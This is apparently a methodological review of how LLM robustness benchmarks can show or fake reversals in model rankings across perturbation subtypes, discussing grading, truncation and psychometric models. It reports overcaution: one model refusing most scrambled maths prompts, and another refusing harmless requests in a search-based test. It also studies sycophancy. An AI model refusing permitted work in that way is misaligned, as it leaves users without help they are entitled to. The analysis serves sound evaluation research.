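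The form of the question can also change how models rank. Gringras tested models on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, using the same items in two forms. GPT-5.2 scored highest when the items were multiple-choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when they were open-ended. The two forms also had different graders, so the switch could come from the models or from the grading. A study that tests typos with multiple-choice questions and false premises with open-ended ones could therefore find a reversal that neither typos nor false premises caused. It can check for this by testing both subtypes in both forms, counting the responses the grading program could not parse for each model and subtype, and grading a sample by a different method.

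Limits on response length can do as much damage. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model, to improve its accuracy on perturbed mathematics problems. Their first tests cut every response off at 100 tokens. The models wrote out their working first, so many responses ended before the answer and the scoring program marked them as empty. This favored any training that shortened responses, whether or not it made them more accurate. On Phi-3.5, one adapter seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but with a limit of 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. For an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, the longer limit turned a gain of 11.6 points into a loss of 7.5.

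Those reversals are in the effect of training, but the same fault could easily reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A writes longer explanations than model B, and distractors make both of them write more. A low limit would then cut off many of A's answers to distractor questions but few of its answers to questions with typos. Researchers can raise the limit until scores stop changing, and report how many responses hit it for each model and subtype. Labiosa and colleagues also recommend a control matched for response length. Excluding unfinished responses doesn't fully solve the problem, because if they cluster in one model's hardest questions, excluding them inflates that model's score. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the limit.

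When another language model marks the responses, its mistakes can produce a false reversal only if it treats the models differently. Suppose a judge fails 10% of good responses and passes 20% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. Every gap between models shrinks to 70% of its true size, but their order stays the same. A judge could cause a false reversal by, for instance, marking down a blunt style that one model uses when it corrects people. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found unequal treatment when judges chose between pairs of responses. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and this advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one. Researchers can detect this bias by swapping the order. To check for other biases, they can have people who don't know which model wrote each response mark a sample from every combination of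 model and subtype, or have a judge from a different developer mark everything again.

Perturbed questions whose official answer no longer holds can also create a false reversal. If 10 of 50 false-premise questions contain premises that are in fact true, a model that correctly treats those premises as true can lose up to 20 percentage points. To find such questions, researchers can ask people to answer the perturbed questions without seeing the originals. They can then remove the questions on which people disagree with the official answer and check whether the reversal remains. A whole set of questions can also fail to measure the intended behaviour. Gringras found that the first set of items chosen to measure sycophancy did not measure it, and replaced them.

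Valid perturbations can also differ in strength. Labiosa and colleagues compared two training methods and found that one did better on typos, scanning errors, speech-like errors and homophones, while the other did better on changes of spacing and capitalisation. They provisionally took this as evidence for two types of perturbation. But they had altered more of the text for some perturbations than for others, and the division disappeared when they altered 10% in every case. Both comparisons used the faulty 100-token limit, so neither is good evidence about the training methods, but they do show that differences in how much text is altered can easily look like differences between types of perturbation.

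Exposure to one subtype in training is harder to classify, because the resulting advantage can be real. A model may have seen the benchmark's own questions (usually called contamination), or its developer may have trained it on many other misspelt questions. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the model on new questions written after its training ended. The advantage should disappear on these if it came from memorised answers and remain if it came from practice. Researchers can then change the template, for instance by replacing swapped letters with missing ones, to see how far the practice carries over.

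In Chen and colleagues' results with working tools, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 scored about 90% on telecom, while the other five models scored between 21% and 39%. On the largest retail set, all seven scored between 67% and 74%. Training on similar telecom tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a general skill that telecom requires, and the scores don't distinguish between them. If training is the explanation, the dimensional claim would be true, but the component claim would still not follow.

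### A reversal across two evaluation runs

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandon a reasonable position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super abandoned its position after a single challenge less often than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (23.6% versus 64.8%), but did so more often in a longer exchange where another argument followed (42.6% versus 33.0%).

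The first gap is far too large to be chance, but the second is less certain. Each percentage comes from about 270 responses to 90 questions, each asked in three phrasings that often had the same outcome. The standard error of the second gap would be 4.2 points if all the responses were independent. Allowing for the correlation between phrasings raises it to about 5.6, so the gap of 9.6 points is 1.7 standard errors.

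It is also unclear whether the two models were tested in the same way. Au and Noronha recomputed the longer-exchange results for Nemotron and Qwen 3 32B with a later version of their software and had the judge, GPT-4o, mark them again. The figures for Llama and Mistral Small come from an earlier run. The two models with recomputed results gave way more often in the longer exchange (42.6% and 50.0%) than the other two (33.0% and 20.8%). The models may really differ, or the new procedure may have raised the rates. Testing all four with the same version would settle the question.

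The marking adds further doubt. In a check of 152 responses, a human annotator thought the model had held its position in 59, but the judge marked 22 of those as giving way. Human annotators also disagreed with each other on 30% of a smaller sample, so the line between holding a position and giving way is hard to draw. The judge counted hedging as giving way, along with changing position, so a model that only adds more qualifications could look less steadfast.

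The reversal between Nemotron and Llama, if it is real, is between short and long conversations, not between kinds of argument. Nemotron gave way less than Llama on all four of the benchmark's kinds of philosophical argument in the single challenge, and more on all four in the longer exchange.

Other models in the study come closer to a reversal. DeepSeek V3.1 gave way on 7 of 23 questions against arguments that nothing can be known for certain, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, set to a medium level of reasoning, gave way on 11. Against arguments that the model's reasoning has no special authority, DeepSeek gave way on 17 of 22 questions and GPT-OSS on 6. The gap on authority is large, but the gap on certainty is only four questions, or 1.2 standard errors, and each model answered each question only once. DeepSeek's rate did vary significantly between the four kinds of argument (p = 0.0068), but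 this was the lowest of eight such p-values. If the kind of argument made no difference to any model, at least one p-value that low would still turn up about 5% of the time.

### Separating a stable effect from noise

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. For a robustness benchmark, a simple version is:

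score = overall average + model + subtype + item + (model × subtype) + (model × item) + run-to-run noise

The model term measures how good a model is overall, and the subtype and item terms measure how hard the questions are for all models. The model × subtype term measures how much better or worse a model does on a subtype than those terms predict. The model × item term measures the same thing for a single question, such as one on a topic the model happens to handle well. A stable reversal requires model × subtype effects. Luck with particular questions falls under model × item, and luck with particular answers falls under run-to-run noise.

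Measuring each source of variation requires a different kind of repetition. Testing many questions per subtype lets researchers separate model × subtype variation from model × item variation, because a real weakness on typos should appear across many misspelt questions. Repeating runs lets them separate model × item variation from run-to-run noise. Anand points out that researchers cannot measure this noise from a single run. Each repeat must also produce a new output. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated judgements were stored copies of earlier ones, which made the judges seem perfectly consistent. Identifiers attached to each response revealed the copying.

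Whether the model × subtype effect counts as noise depends on the purpose of the test. *AI Cartography* (2026) treats the equivalent effect for whole benchmarks as error, because it changes a model's rank from one benchmark to the next. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that adding questions cannot remove this error from an overall ranking. If σ²(ms) is the variance of the model × subtype effects and a benchmark has k subtypes, an error variance of σ²(ms)/k remains even with unlimited questions in each subtype, and only adding subtypes reduces it. For tests of AI agents, they estimated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

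Someone studying reversals wants to measure that same variation, and more questions do help with this. Suppose that true model × subtype effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that noise in each subtype score has a standard deviation of 7, as it would with 50 questions. The variances are then about 25 and 50, so only a third of the variation in the observed effects is real. With 500 questions, the noise variance falls to 5 and five-sixths of the variation is real. If a model does 12 points better on typos than its overall ability predicts, the best estimate of its true advantage is 4 points with 50 questions and 10 points with 500. Shrinking the estimates in this way guards against mistaking the largest chance differences in a big table for real effects.

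The floor and ceiling of a percentage scale can also create a model × subtype effect on their own, for the same reason that robustness drops can cross when scores don't. Hardy and colleagues therefore model the log-odds that each answer is correct. On that scale, the shared-difficulty explanation predicts no model × subtype effect if accuracy follows the logistic curve used earlier. But a nonzero effect isn't necessarily a reversal, as the earlier example of a steep and a gentle subtype showed, so researchers still have to check that the two models' estimated scores change order.

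A stable effect can also come from the measuring instrument. If the same judge scores every false-premise response and marks down model A's style, A will do badly in every run and on every new set of questions. Varying the judge as well makes it possible to estimate this model × judge effect. Anand did this with 42 systems, scored from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation tasks, the ranking's reliability could not rise above about 0.80 with a single judge chosen from six current models, however many questions it marked. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit for the software that connects a model to its tools. On one web-browsing benchmark, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, because each model's results depended so heavily on that software.

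Estimating these effects requires many models and many subtypes. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks and estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The study collected more than 60,000 responses, but from too few models and benchmarks to narrow that range.

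## Tests that compare models across subtypes

Researchers found uneven failures in language models well before chatbots became common. In 2019, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS, a test of natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Models usually learned this task from large collections of sentence pairs in which a second sentence that reused words from the first tended to follow from it. A model could therefore do well by looking for shared words, without working out who did what to whom. HANS contains 30,000 pairs in 30 subcases, and such shortcuts give the wrong answer in half of the subcases. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it.

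McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used HANS to test how much these shortcuts depend on chance in training. They further trained the language model BERT on the same sentence pairs 100 times, varying only the order of the pairs and the random starting values of the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a decision. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but they ranged from 0% to 66.2% on the HANS subcase where subject and object are swapped, as with the doctor and the lawyer.

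Models from different companies differ in size, design and training text, and any of these could explain why one does badly on a subtype. The BERT runs shared all three, so these factors can't explain the spread in their accuracy. Sampling error can't either, because a subcase with 1,000 pairs has a standard error below 2 points. Accuracy on a subtype can therefore vary widely while general accuracy hardly changes.

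The shared-difficulty explanation could still account for this result if the swapped sentences lie on a very steep part of the curve, where a tiny gain in ability brings a large gain in score. The runs should then rank in the same order on both tests, but their standard scores are so close together that noise would hide much of that order. The ranges also don't show whether the runs that failed on swapped sentences failed on the other subcases too. If they did, one extra quantity, such as reliance on shared words, might describe all of HANS. The experiment is strong evidence that performance on a subtype can vary independently of general accuracy, but weaker evidence that performance on one subtype varies independently of performance on another.

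### Hard for everyone, or a change of order

Training a large current model 100 times would be extremely expensive, so recent studies compare finished models and lack the control that McCoy, Min and Linzen had. Their results can contain two patterns that are easy to confuse. In *subtype difficulty*, every model scores lower on one subtype than on another. In *model-by-subtype interaction*, the gap between two subtypes depends on the model, and two models may rank in opposite orders on the two subtypes. Separate weaknesses and one shared difficulty can both explain subtype difficulty, so only such reversals can help distinguish them.

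Both patterns appear in *ToolRobustBench*, a benchmark for models that use outside software. It tested seven models on the same 48 tasks in 14 altered forms, each at three strengths. The forms fall into four families: changes to the names and descriptions of the tools, changes to the user's request, damage to what a tool returns, and faults while it runs. Average success ranged from 14.2% when part of the returned evidence was missing to 93.0% when the tools had unfamiliar names. The four families had the same order of difficulty for all seven models, which is a clear case of subtype difficulty. Changed tools were the easiest, followed by changed requests, then faults while a tool runs, and damaged returns were the hardest.

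But the models rank very differently in the easiest and hardest families. Of the 21 pairs of models, 11 switch order between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads in both, but below it the ranking on changed tools is almost unrelated to the ranking on damaged returns. Results for three models show why these reversals need careful interpretation.

| Model | Changed tools | Damaged returns | Same task, undamaged returns |
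|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.8% | 31.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 93.1% | 38.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 50.3% | 97.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash beats GPT-5.4 mini by 10 points on changed tools but loses by 18 on damaged returns. The damage did not cause this deficit, because DeepSeek already trailed by 23 points when the returns were intact. It may have had trouble with the form of the task or with the connection to its provider, which *ToolRobustBench* lists as a remaining source of variation.

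Qwen-Plus is a better example. It was perfect on undamaged returns, and it still beats GPT-5.4 mini on changed tools and loses to it on damaged returns. Both gaps are about four standard errors if every record counts as independent, but the true margin is smaller because the records are all versions of 48 tasks. On damaged returns, GPT-5.4 mini leads only under light damage (70.3% against 52.6%) and medium damage (64.1% against 41.7%). Under heavy damage, both models score below 20% and Qwen-Plus is slightly ahead. This looks like a real interaction between choosing a tool and reconstructing its result, although the evidence is one pair of models picked out of many.

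The hardest subtype also shows that items can be hard for every model because the text no longer contains the answer. An annotator checked 60 of the items with missing evidence and found the correct answer at least partly recoverable in 41, but in only 7 of the 20 with the heaviest damage. At that level, the seven models between them solved 1 item out of 48. Neither general ability nor a specialised part of the model can help when the answer is missing, so these items cannot distinguish the two explanations.

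### A ladder of severity

Golsefid graded changes to questions on five levels, whereas most perturbation studies alter each question once, at a single strength. A language model wrote 5,673 altered versions of 100 grade-school problems, in seven families. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 versions for changing the meaning or failing in some other way, and four models answered the remaining 4,473. Six families keep the original answer: paraphrase, noise such as misspellings, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding on the same topic, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to refuse or point out the fault.

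Conflicting instructions, such as an added sentence telling the model to ignore the question, produced pure subtype difficulty. All four models lost between 11 and 20 points without changing rank. The reversal between gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini on noise and padding, described earlier, extends to irrelevant sentences.

| | Unaltered | Noise | Irrelevant sentences | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.893 | 0.853 | 0.683 | 0.648 |
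| phi4-mini | 0.723 | 0.472 | 0.729 | 0.776 |

Noise lowered gpt-4o-mini's score by 4 points and phi4-mini's by 25, while padding lowered gpt-4o-mini's by 25 points and did not lower phi4-mini's. Among these studies, this is the closest match to the neuropsychologists' double dissociation. The results for both families that add text are in the same direction, which makes luck a less plausible explanation. A single level of difficulty per item can't produce this pattern if more capable models do better on every family.

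Faults in the test could still produce this result. The language model that wrote the padding may have restated some problems more clearly, which would help a weak model most. When the scoring program found no properly formatted answer, it took the last number in the response, so a model that ended with a remark about the irrelevant material could have a correct solution marked wrong. Reading a sample of gpt-4o-mini's wrong answers to padded problems would show whether the model used the extra material in its working or only mentioned it at the end.

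The five kinds of unanswerable problem contain another reversal, although Golsefid presents them as a weakness that all the models share. When a problem left out a necessary quantity, every model noticed at least 92% of the time. When it rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise worked out a number. But phi4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary problems, objected 47% of the time. The instructions asked for a final numerical answer, so the result may reflect how closely each model follows instructions more than its ability to spot impossible premises. Asking the same questions with explicit permission to say that a problem has no answer would help to separate the two.

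The ladder is a poor tool for comparing models. Golsefid defines a model's *collapse point* as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its own score on unaltered problems. That threshold is 78% for o4-mini and 58% for phi4-mini. A score of 70% therefore counts as a collapse for o4-mini but not for phi4-mini, so the stronger model can appear to break sooner. The levels are not comparable between families either. For most families, the level depends on how much of the text changed, but a few misspelt words may do more harm than a long irrelevant paragraph. For the unanswerable problems, the five levels are the five kinds of fault.

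### Scrambled competition problems

Models differ more when the problems are harder and the changes are stranger. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 14 perturbations to the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Most of the perturbations turn the text into a puzzle, for example by writing it backwards, alternating its letters with those of another problem, or winding it through a grid. The prompt explains the rule, and the model has to recover the problem before solving it. Across eight models, the average drop in accuracy ranged from 7% for GPT-5.4 to 55% for Nemotron-7B, a small model from NVIDIA. The drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10%.

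Two of the grids differ only in the direction of the text. In one, the text runs along the rows, alternating left to right and right to left. In the other, it runs down one column and up the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the rows and 65% on the columns, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. Gemini's drop of 33 points is more than twice Qwen's 15, but the drops are similar in log-odds, at about 3.3 for Gemini and 2.9 for Qwen. Qwen's log-odds figure is very rough because its column score is near 1%. Still, the result matches what the shared-difficulty explanation predicts, which is that reading by columns adds about the same difficulty for two models of very different ability.

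Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception to this pattern. Its average drop was 41.7%, close to Qwen3-30B's 47%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute it to refusals. Claude declined most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, though the scores alone cannot confirm this. If they are right, Claude fails on certain subtypes for reasons that have little to do with the problems' difficulty, and its developer could presumably change the refusals without changing its mathematical ability. This would support the modular explanation, though most people would hesitate to call the refusals a weakness in reasoning.

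Some of the other failures are hard to classify. Nemotron-7B got no problems right when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle. Its responses averaged 27,000 tokens and the limit was 32,000, so many may have ended before they reached an answer. The limit matters less for Qwen3-30B on the column grid. It failed on 99% of those problems, but its responses averaged 13,000 tokens, so no more than about 40% of them can have reached the limit. Several models also scored zero on the hardest scrambles, which leaves nothing to compare.

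### Long chains, distractors and contradictions

The AIME problems and the tool-use tasks mix several demands in one question. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tried to vary one demand at a time. They gave sixteen openly available models identical artificial rules of the form "If X then Y", with meaningless names in place of X and Y. The first part of the test lengthened the chain of rules from 1 step to 128. The second kept the chain at 4 steps and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. In the third, a premise contradicted something the chain implied. Models had to answer True, False or Indeterminate. Each condition had 20 trials, except for contradictions, which had 40.

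Chain length and distractors barely separated the models. Fourteen of the sixteen were right at least 95% of the time on 128-step chains, and nine stayed at or above 95% with every number of distractors. The most likely case of two models swapping rank between these parts is a pair of DeepSeek models that write out their reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model got 17 of 20 long chains right, and an 8-billion-parameter model got 14. With 64 distractors, the larger model got only 13 right, while the smaller one must have got at least 19 because it had not yet fallen below 95%. The gap on distractors is probably real, but the gap on chains is only three questions and could be chance. Following long chains and resisting distractors may well be different abilities, but this test was too easy to show whether they are.

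Contradictions produced much larger differences. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got all 20 of the longest chains right but caught none of the 40 contradictions. The smaller DeepSeek model got 14 of the chains right and caught 29 of the contradictions. All seven models in the study that answer directly, without long written reasoning, were perfect on the longest chains, but the best of them caught only one contradiction in 320 trials.

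This reversal is too large and consistent to be luck, but the answer key could explain it. The correct answer was always True for chains and distractors, and always Indeterminate for contradictions. A model that tended to answer True would therefore score higher on chains and distractors and lower on contradictions, just as a high threshold for objecting raises some scores and lowers others in tests of false premises. The direct models did not always answer True, since Llama's score fell to 90% with 32 distractors, but they may have strongly favoured it. They were also limited to 128 tokens of output, while the reasoning models had several thousand.

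The answer key is open to dispute. Islam and colleagues point out that the prompt did not include an instruction to choose Indeterminate when premises conflict, and that in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, including the one in question. A model that follows the chain and answers True has therefore made no error in classical logic. Adding chains with a missing link, where Indeterminate is correct without any contradiction, would show which models can avoid answering True when it is wrong.

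One pair of models, Google's Gemma 4 12B and the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, had the same output limit of 6,144 tokens. The 12B model did better with 128 distractors, scoring at least 95% against E2B's 80%, but worse on contradictions, where it got 3 of 40 right against E2B's 27. The gap on contradictions is very large, but the gap on distractors is only three or four questions, so only the contradictions result is secure. If the reversal holds up on a larger test, size and general ability cannot explain it, though a difference in the models' bias towards answering True still could.

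### Models with a common ancestor

The BERT experiment was persuasive because the runs had so much in common. Researchers can get some of the same advantage by comparing a model with versions of it that have had extra training. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that answer questions about images, comparing two base models with six versions of them that developers had trained to reason at length before answering.

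Their benchmark, Distract-Bench, contains 506 images to which an image generator added a clear, true and irrelevant detail. Human experts checked that the correct answer had not changed. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also degraded the original 506 images with effects such as noise and blur. Degradation makes the evidence harder to see, while the added details leave it visible but give the model other information it could use.

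The measure was the share of its original accuracy that each model kept. On degraded images, the reasoning models kept an average of 1.3 percentage points more than their base models. On images with distracting details, they kept less in all six pairs, by an average of 5.0 points. Extra training in reasoning therefore seems to have reduced resistance to distraction while leaving resistance to blur and noise roughly unchanged.

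Shares of original accuracy have the same problem as drops, so the scores themselves need comparing. At least two models seem to score above their base model, Qwen2.5-VL, on some tests and below it on others. OpenVLThinker scored 82.2% on the clean images, and the base model scored 80.0%. OpenVLThinker also kept a larger share of its accuracy on degraded images, so its score there should also be higher. But with distracting details it scored 69.4%, and the base model scored 73.7%. MM-Eureka shows the same pattern with smaller gaps. MMR1, another descendant, stayed ahead of the base model throughout, and R1-OneVision stayed behind.

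With 506 images, a gap of four points is about one and a half standard errors, or somewhat more after accounting for the fact that both models were tested on the same images. All six pairs show a gap in the same direction, but five of them share Qwen2.5-VL as their base. If that model happened to do well on these particular distractions, all five models built on it would look fragile. The study is better understood as two comparisons, one for each base model, and the gap for the other base model was 3.3 points. The results suggest a plausible interaction, and the method is a good way to look for others.

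Qwen2.5-VL gave a wrong answer that mentioned the added detail on 8.9% of the images, and its descendants did so on 9.9% to 15.2%. One possible cause is that long reasoning gives an irrelevant detail more chances to enter the argument. But longer responses also mention more details in general, so some of these mentions may not have contributed to the errors.

### Did the models face the same prompts?

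The most striking reversal in these studies is between two Claude models in *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for ordinary behaviour in the wrong context, such as writing code for someone who did not want any, or analysing a problem coldly when the user was in distress. They attribute such failures to accidental patterns in the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. For each model and behaviour, they report what percentage of 75 test outputs were failures.

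| Behaviour | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted code | 15% | 32% |
| Cold analysis | 91% | 39% |
| Misplaced mathematics | 0% | 0% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 39% | 9% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 1% |

Sonnet does better than Opus on code and much worse on cold analysis. If these were scores on a common set of questions, this would be a strong reversal, with a gap of about eight standard errors on analysis and about two and a half on code.

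Sonnet and Opus were tested on different prompts, each set selected for causing failures in that model. Murray and colleagues used an automated search that adapts to the model it is testing. It begins by combining random features, such as "the query is in Russian", and has a language model write prompts that contain them. Another model scores how badly the responses fail. The search then favours the features that produced the worst failures, writes about 360 new prompts, and repeats this up to 20 times, keeping the worst examples it has found.

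The percentages therefore measure how well the search succeeded, which can differ greatly from how often a model fails. A failure that affects one prompt in a hundred and one that affects a third of prompts could both end at 100%, because the search needs only a few examples to find more. A failure that requires an unusual combination of features might never turn up and would be recorded as 0%. The 75 outputs are also less independent than answers to 75 separate questions would be, because the researchers typically ran 15 searches side by side and each converged on its own kind of prompt. If every search supplied five outputs, Sonnet's 15% on code corresponds to about two successful searches and Opus's 32% to about five, so luck in three searches could account for the difference.

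Murray and colleagues checked that the failures were not flukes. In nine of their experiments, they took the top 45 prompts, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 responses to every version. Failure rates mostly stayed in the tens of percent. This confirms that the tested model has the weakness, but it doesn't show whether another model has it too. To compare Sonnet with Opus, researchers could give each model the prompts that the search found for the other, along with prompts found by attacking a third model. The third set matters because prompts chosen for defeating Sonnet will make Sonnet look worse than it is.

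The same study also compares two models more fairly. Tülu 3, an assistant with public training data, was trained on many examples that contained labels such as "Context:" and asked for a one-word answer. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in that style, without asking for short answers, and gave both versions to Tülu 3 and Qwen2-7B. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B's responses and accuracy hardly changed. Because both models saw the same questions, this is a real interaction between model and perturbation, at least in the size of the drop. The likely cause is Tülu 3's training, since it often stopped showing its working when a question resembled the examples that had taught it to answer briefly.

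Weaknesses that come from training examples in this way may not follow the boundaries of a benchmark's subtypes. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 2+5=7?", it said no in all 20 attempts. When they asked "Can 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?", it never said no. All three questions contain the same sum and would count as paraphrases of one another. Haiku's score on a paraphrase subtype would therefore depend heavily on which wordings the designers chose, and so would its rank against a model that has trouble with different wordings.

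## Statistical models of many language models at once

A reversal between two language models is weak evidence if somebody found it by searching a large table. Researchers can instead fit one statistical model to the results of dozens or thousands of language models and estimate how much of the variation a single ability explains. Psychologists have studied people this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence to explain this. Language models usually show a strong general factor too. The implications for robustness are less clear, because even a very strong general factor can leave room for many true reversals.

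### An ability plus a profile

*Item response theory* is a family of models from educational testing that give the probability of a correct answer to a single question. The logistic curve used earlier, where only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, is the simplest of them. A version that allows for subtypes is

P(model i answers item j of subtype s correctly) = logistic(a_s(θ_i + δ_is) − b_j)

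where:

- θ_i (theta) is the general ability of model i, which is the same on every subtype
- δ_is (delta) is how much better or worse model i copes with subtype s than its general ability suggests
- b_j is the difficulty of item j, which is the same for every model
- a_s is how steeply success on subtype s rises with ability.

Under the shared-difficulty explanation, every delta is zero. If each a_s is also positive, the models rank in the same order on every subtype, in line with the earlier proof. Nonzero deltas can reverse that order, but only if they outweigh the gap in general ability. Suppose model A has an ability of 1.2 and model B has 1.0. Both have a delta of zero on typos, but on false premises A has a delta of −0.3 and B has +0.1. If a_s and b_j are both 1, A leads on typos by 55% to 50%, and B leads on false premises by 52% to 48%.

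Only the sum of θ and δ affects a model's answers, so researchers need a convention to separate them, such as making each model's δ values average zero. General ability then accounts for a share r = var(θ)/(var(θ) + var(δ)) of the variance between models on a subtype, where var(θ) is the variance of θ across models and var(δ) is the variance of δ. If θ and δ are normally distributed and the δ values for different subtypes are unrelated, the proportion of model pairs whose true order differs between two subtypes is arccos(r)/π.

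| Standard deviation of ability | Standard deviation of deltas | Share due to general ability | Pairs that truly reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 90% | 14% |
| 1.7 | 1 | 75% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |

Even if general ability accounts for 90% of the variance, about one in seven pairs of models will rank in opposite orders on any two subtypes. This proportion is higher among models of similar ability.

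The subtype-specific weaknesses are equally large in all three rows, and only the spread of ability differs. A researcher could therefore get the top row's result by testing very small models alongside the newest large ones, or the bottom row's result by testing only leading models. Both figures are correct, but the top one mostly reflects how much the chosen models differed in ability.

### Factor and bifactor models

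Leaderboards often publish one average score per model and benchmark rather than individual answers. *Factor analysis* can work with these averages. After rescaling each test's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a model with one factor is

z_is = λ_s θ_i + e_is

where z_is is model i's score on test s, λ_s (lambda) is the test's *loading*, or how strongly it depends on the factor, and e_is is everything else. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, which is 81% and 64% for these two.

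Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that factor analysis approximates a type of item response model if researchers first convert the averages to log-odds. The e_is term then contains both the model's delta on that test and noise. Researchers can't separate the two with a single score per test, but they can if they split each subtype's questions into halves. Suppose scores on two halves of the typo questions correlate at 0.92, while scores on half of the typo questions and half of the false-premise questions correlate at 0.85. Noise affects both correlations, so the extra 0.07 comes from something the typo questions share with each other.

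A *bifactor model* adds group factors to the general one:

z_is = λ_s θ_i + γ_s η_ig + e_is

Each test belongs to one group g. η_ig (eta) is the model's strength in that group, and γ_s (gamma) is the test's loading on the group factor. Swapped letters, missing letters and scanning errors might form one group, and false premises and contradictory instructions another. If three typo tests each have a general loading of 0.9, the general factor predicts correlations of 0.81 between them. If the real correlations are 0.90, the group factor accounts for the remaining 0.09. If each group contains a single subtype and researchers have the individual answers, the bifactor model becomes the item response equation above, with delta as the group factor.

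If robustness failures reflect one shared difficulty, the group loadings should be zero. Large group loadings would support the dimensional claim, but they wouldn't identify the cause, which could still be a readiness to object or a difference in training text.

### How strong the general factor is

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports the largest share of variance explained by a single factor in a broad sample. One factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark. This is strong evidence that models good at one of these benchmarks tend to be good at the rest. But if none of the remaining variance were noise, about 2,800 of the 12,090 pairs of models would change order between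 two typical benchmarks. Some of it is noise, so the true number is lower.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports an even larger share. The study collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores are missing. Among eight of the benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. One passage mistakenly gives the number of benchmarks as six, which would form only 15 pairs. In a different set of six benchmarks, which includes newer tests, the correlation between a programming benchmark and a hard general-knowledge benchmark was only 0.04.

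Five benchmarks had complete scores for 19 models. The first principal component, the weighted combination of these scores that captures the most variance, explained 90% of it. The models ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, so much of the shared variation is progress over time. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend in release date from each benchmark, the component's share of the variance fell to 77%.

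Krakauer also tested for a second component by comparing the results with randomly shuffled scores, and found none. But this test could not have detected one. The variances of five standardised benchmarks add up to 5, and the first component accounted for 4.50, leaving about 0.5 for all the others. A second component needed 1.48 to pass. The test can therefore miss a real second factor when the first is strong.

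After the first component was removed, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence that models trade one ability off against another. But the average would be about −1/4 with or without trade-offs, because removing a component on which five tests load almost equally forces each model's remaining scores to sum to nearly zero. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59, and grade-school mathematics and programming at +0.53, which is what group factors would produce. However, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science may not be stable, since it was +0.92 among seven models from the year to March 2024 and only +0.13 among seven from the following six months.

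Between those two periods, the general factor's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising their models. But average scores also rose, from 59% to 80%, and models near the top of a scale have less room to differ in general ability. This could have lowered the share even if the models had not become more specialised.

### Size, kinship and the number of factors

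A general factor may also reflect model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in each model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Removing the part of each score that model size predicted lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance from about 62% to 49%.

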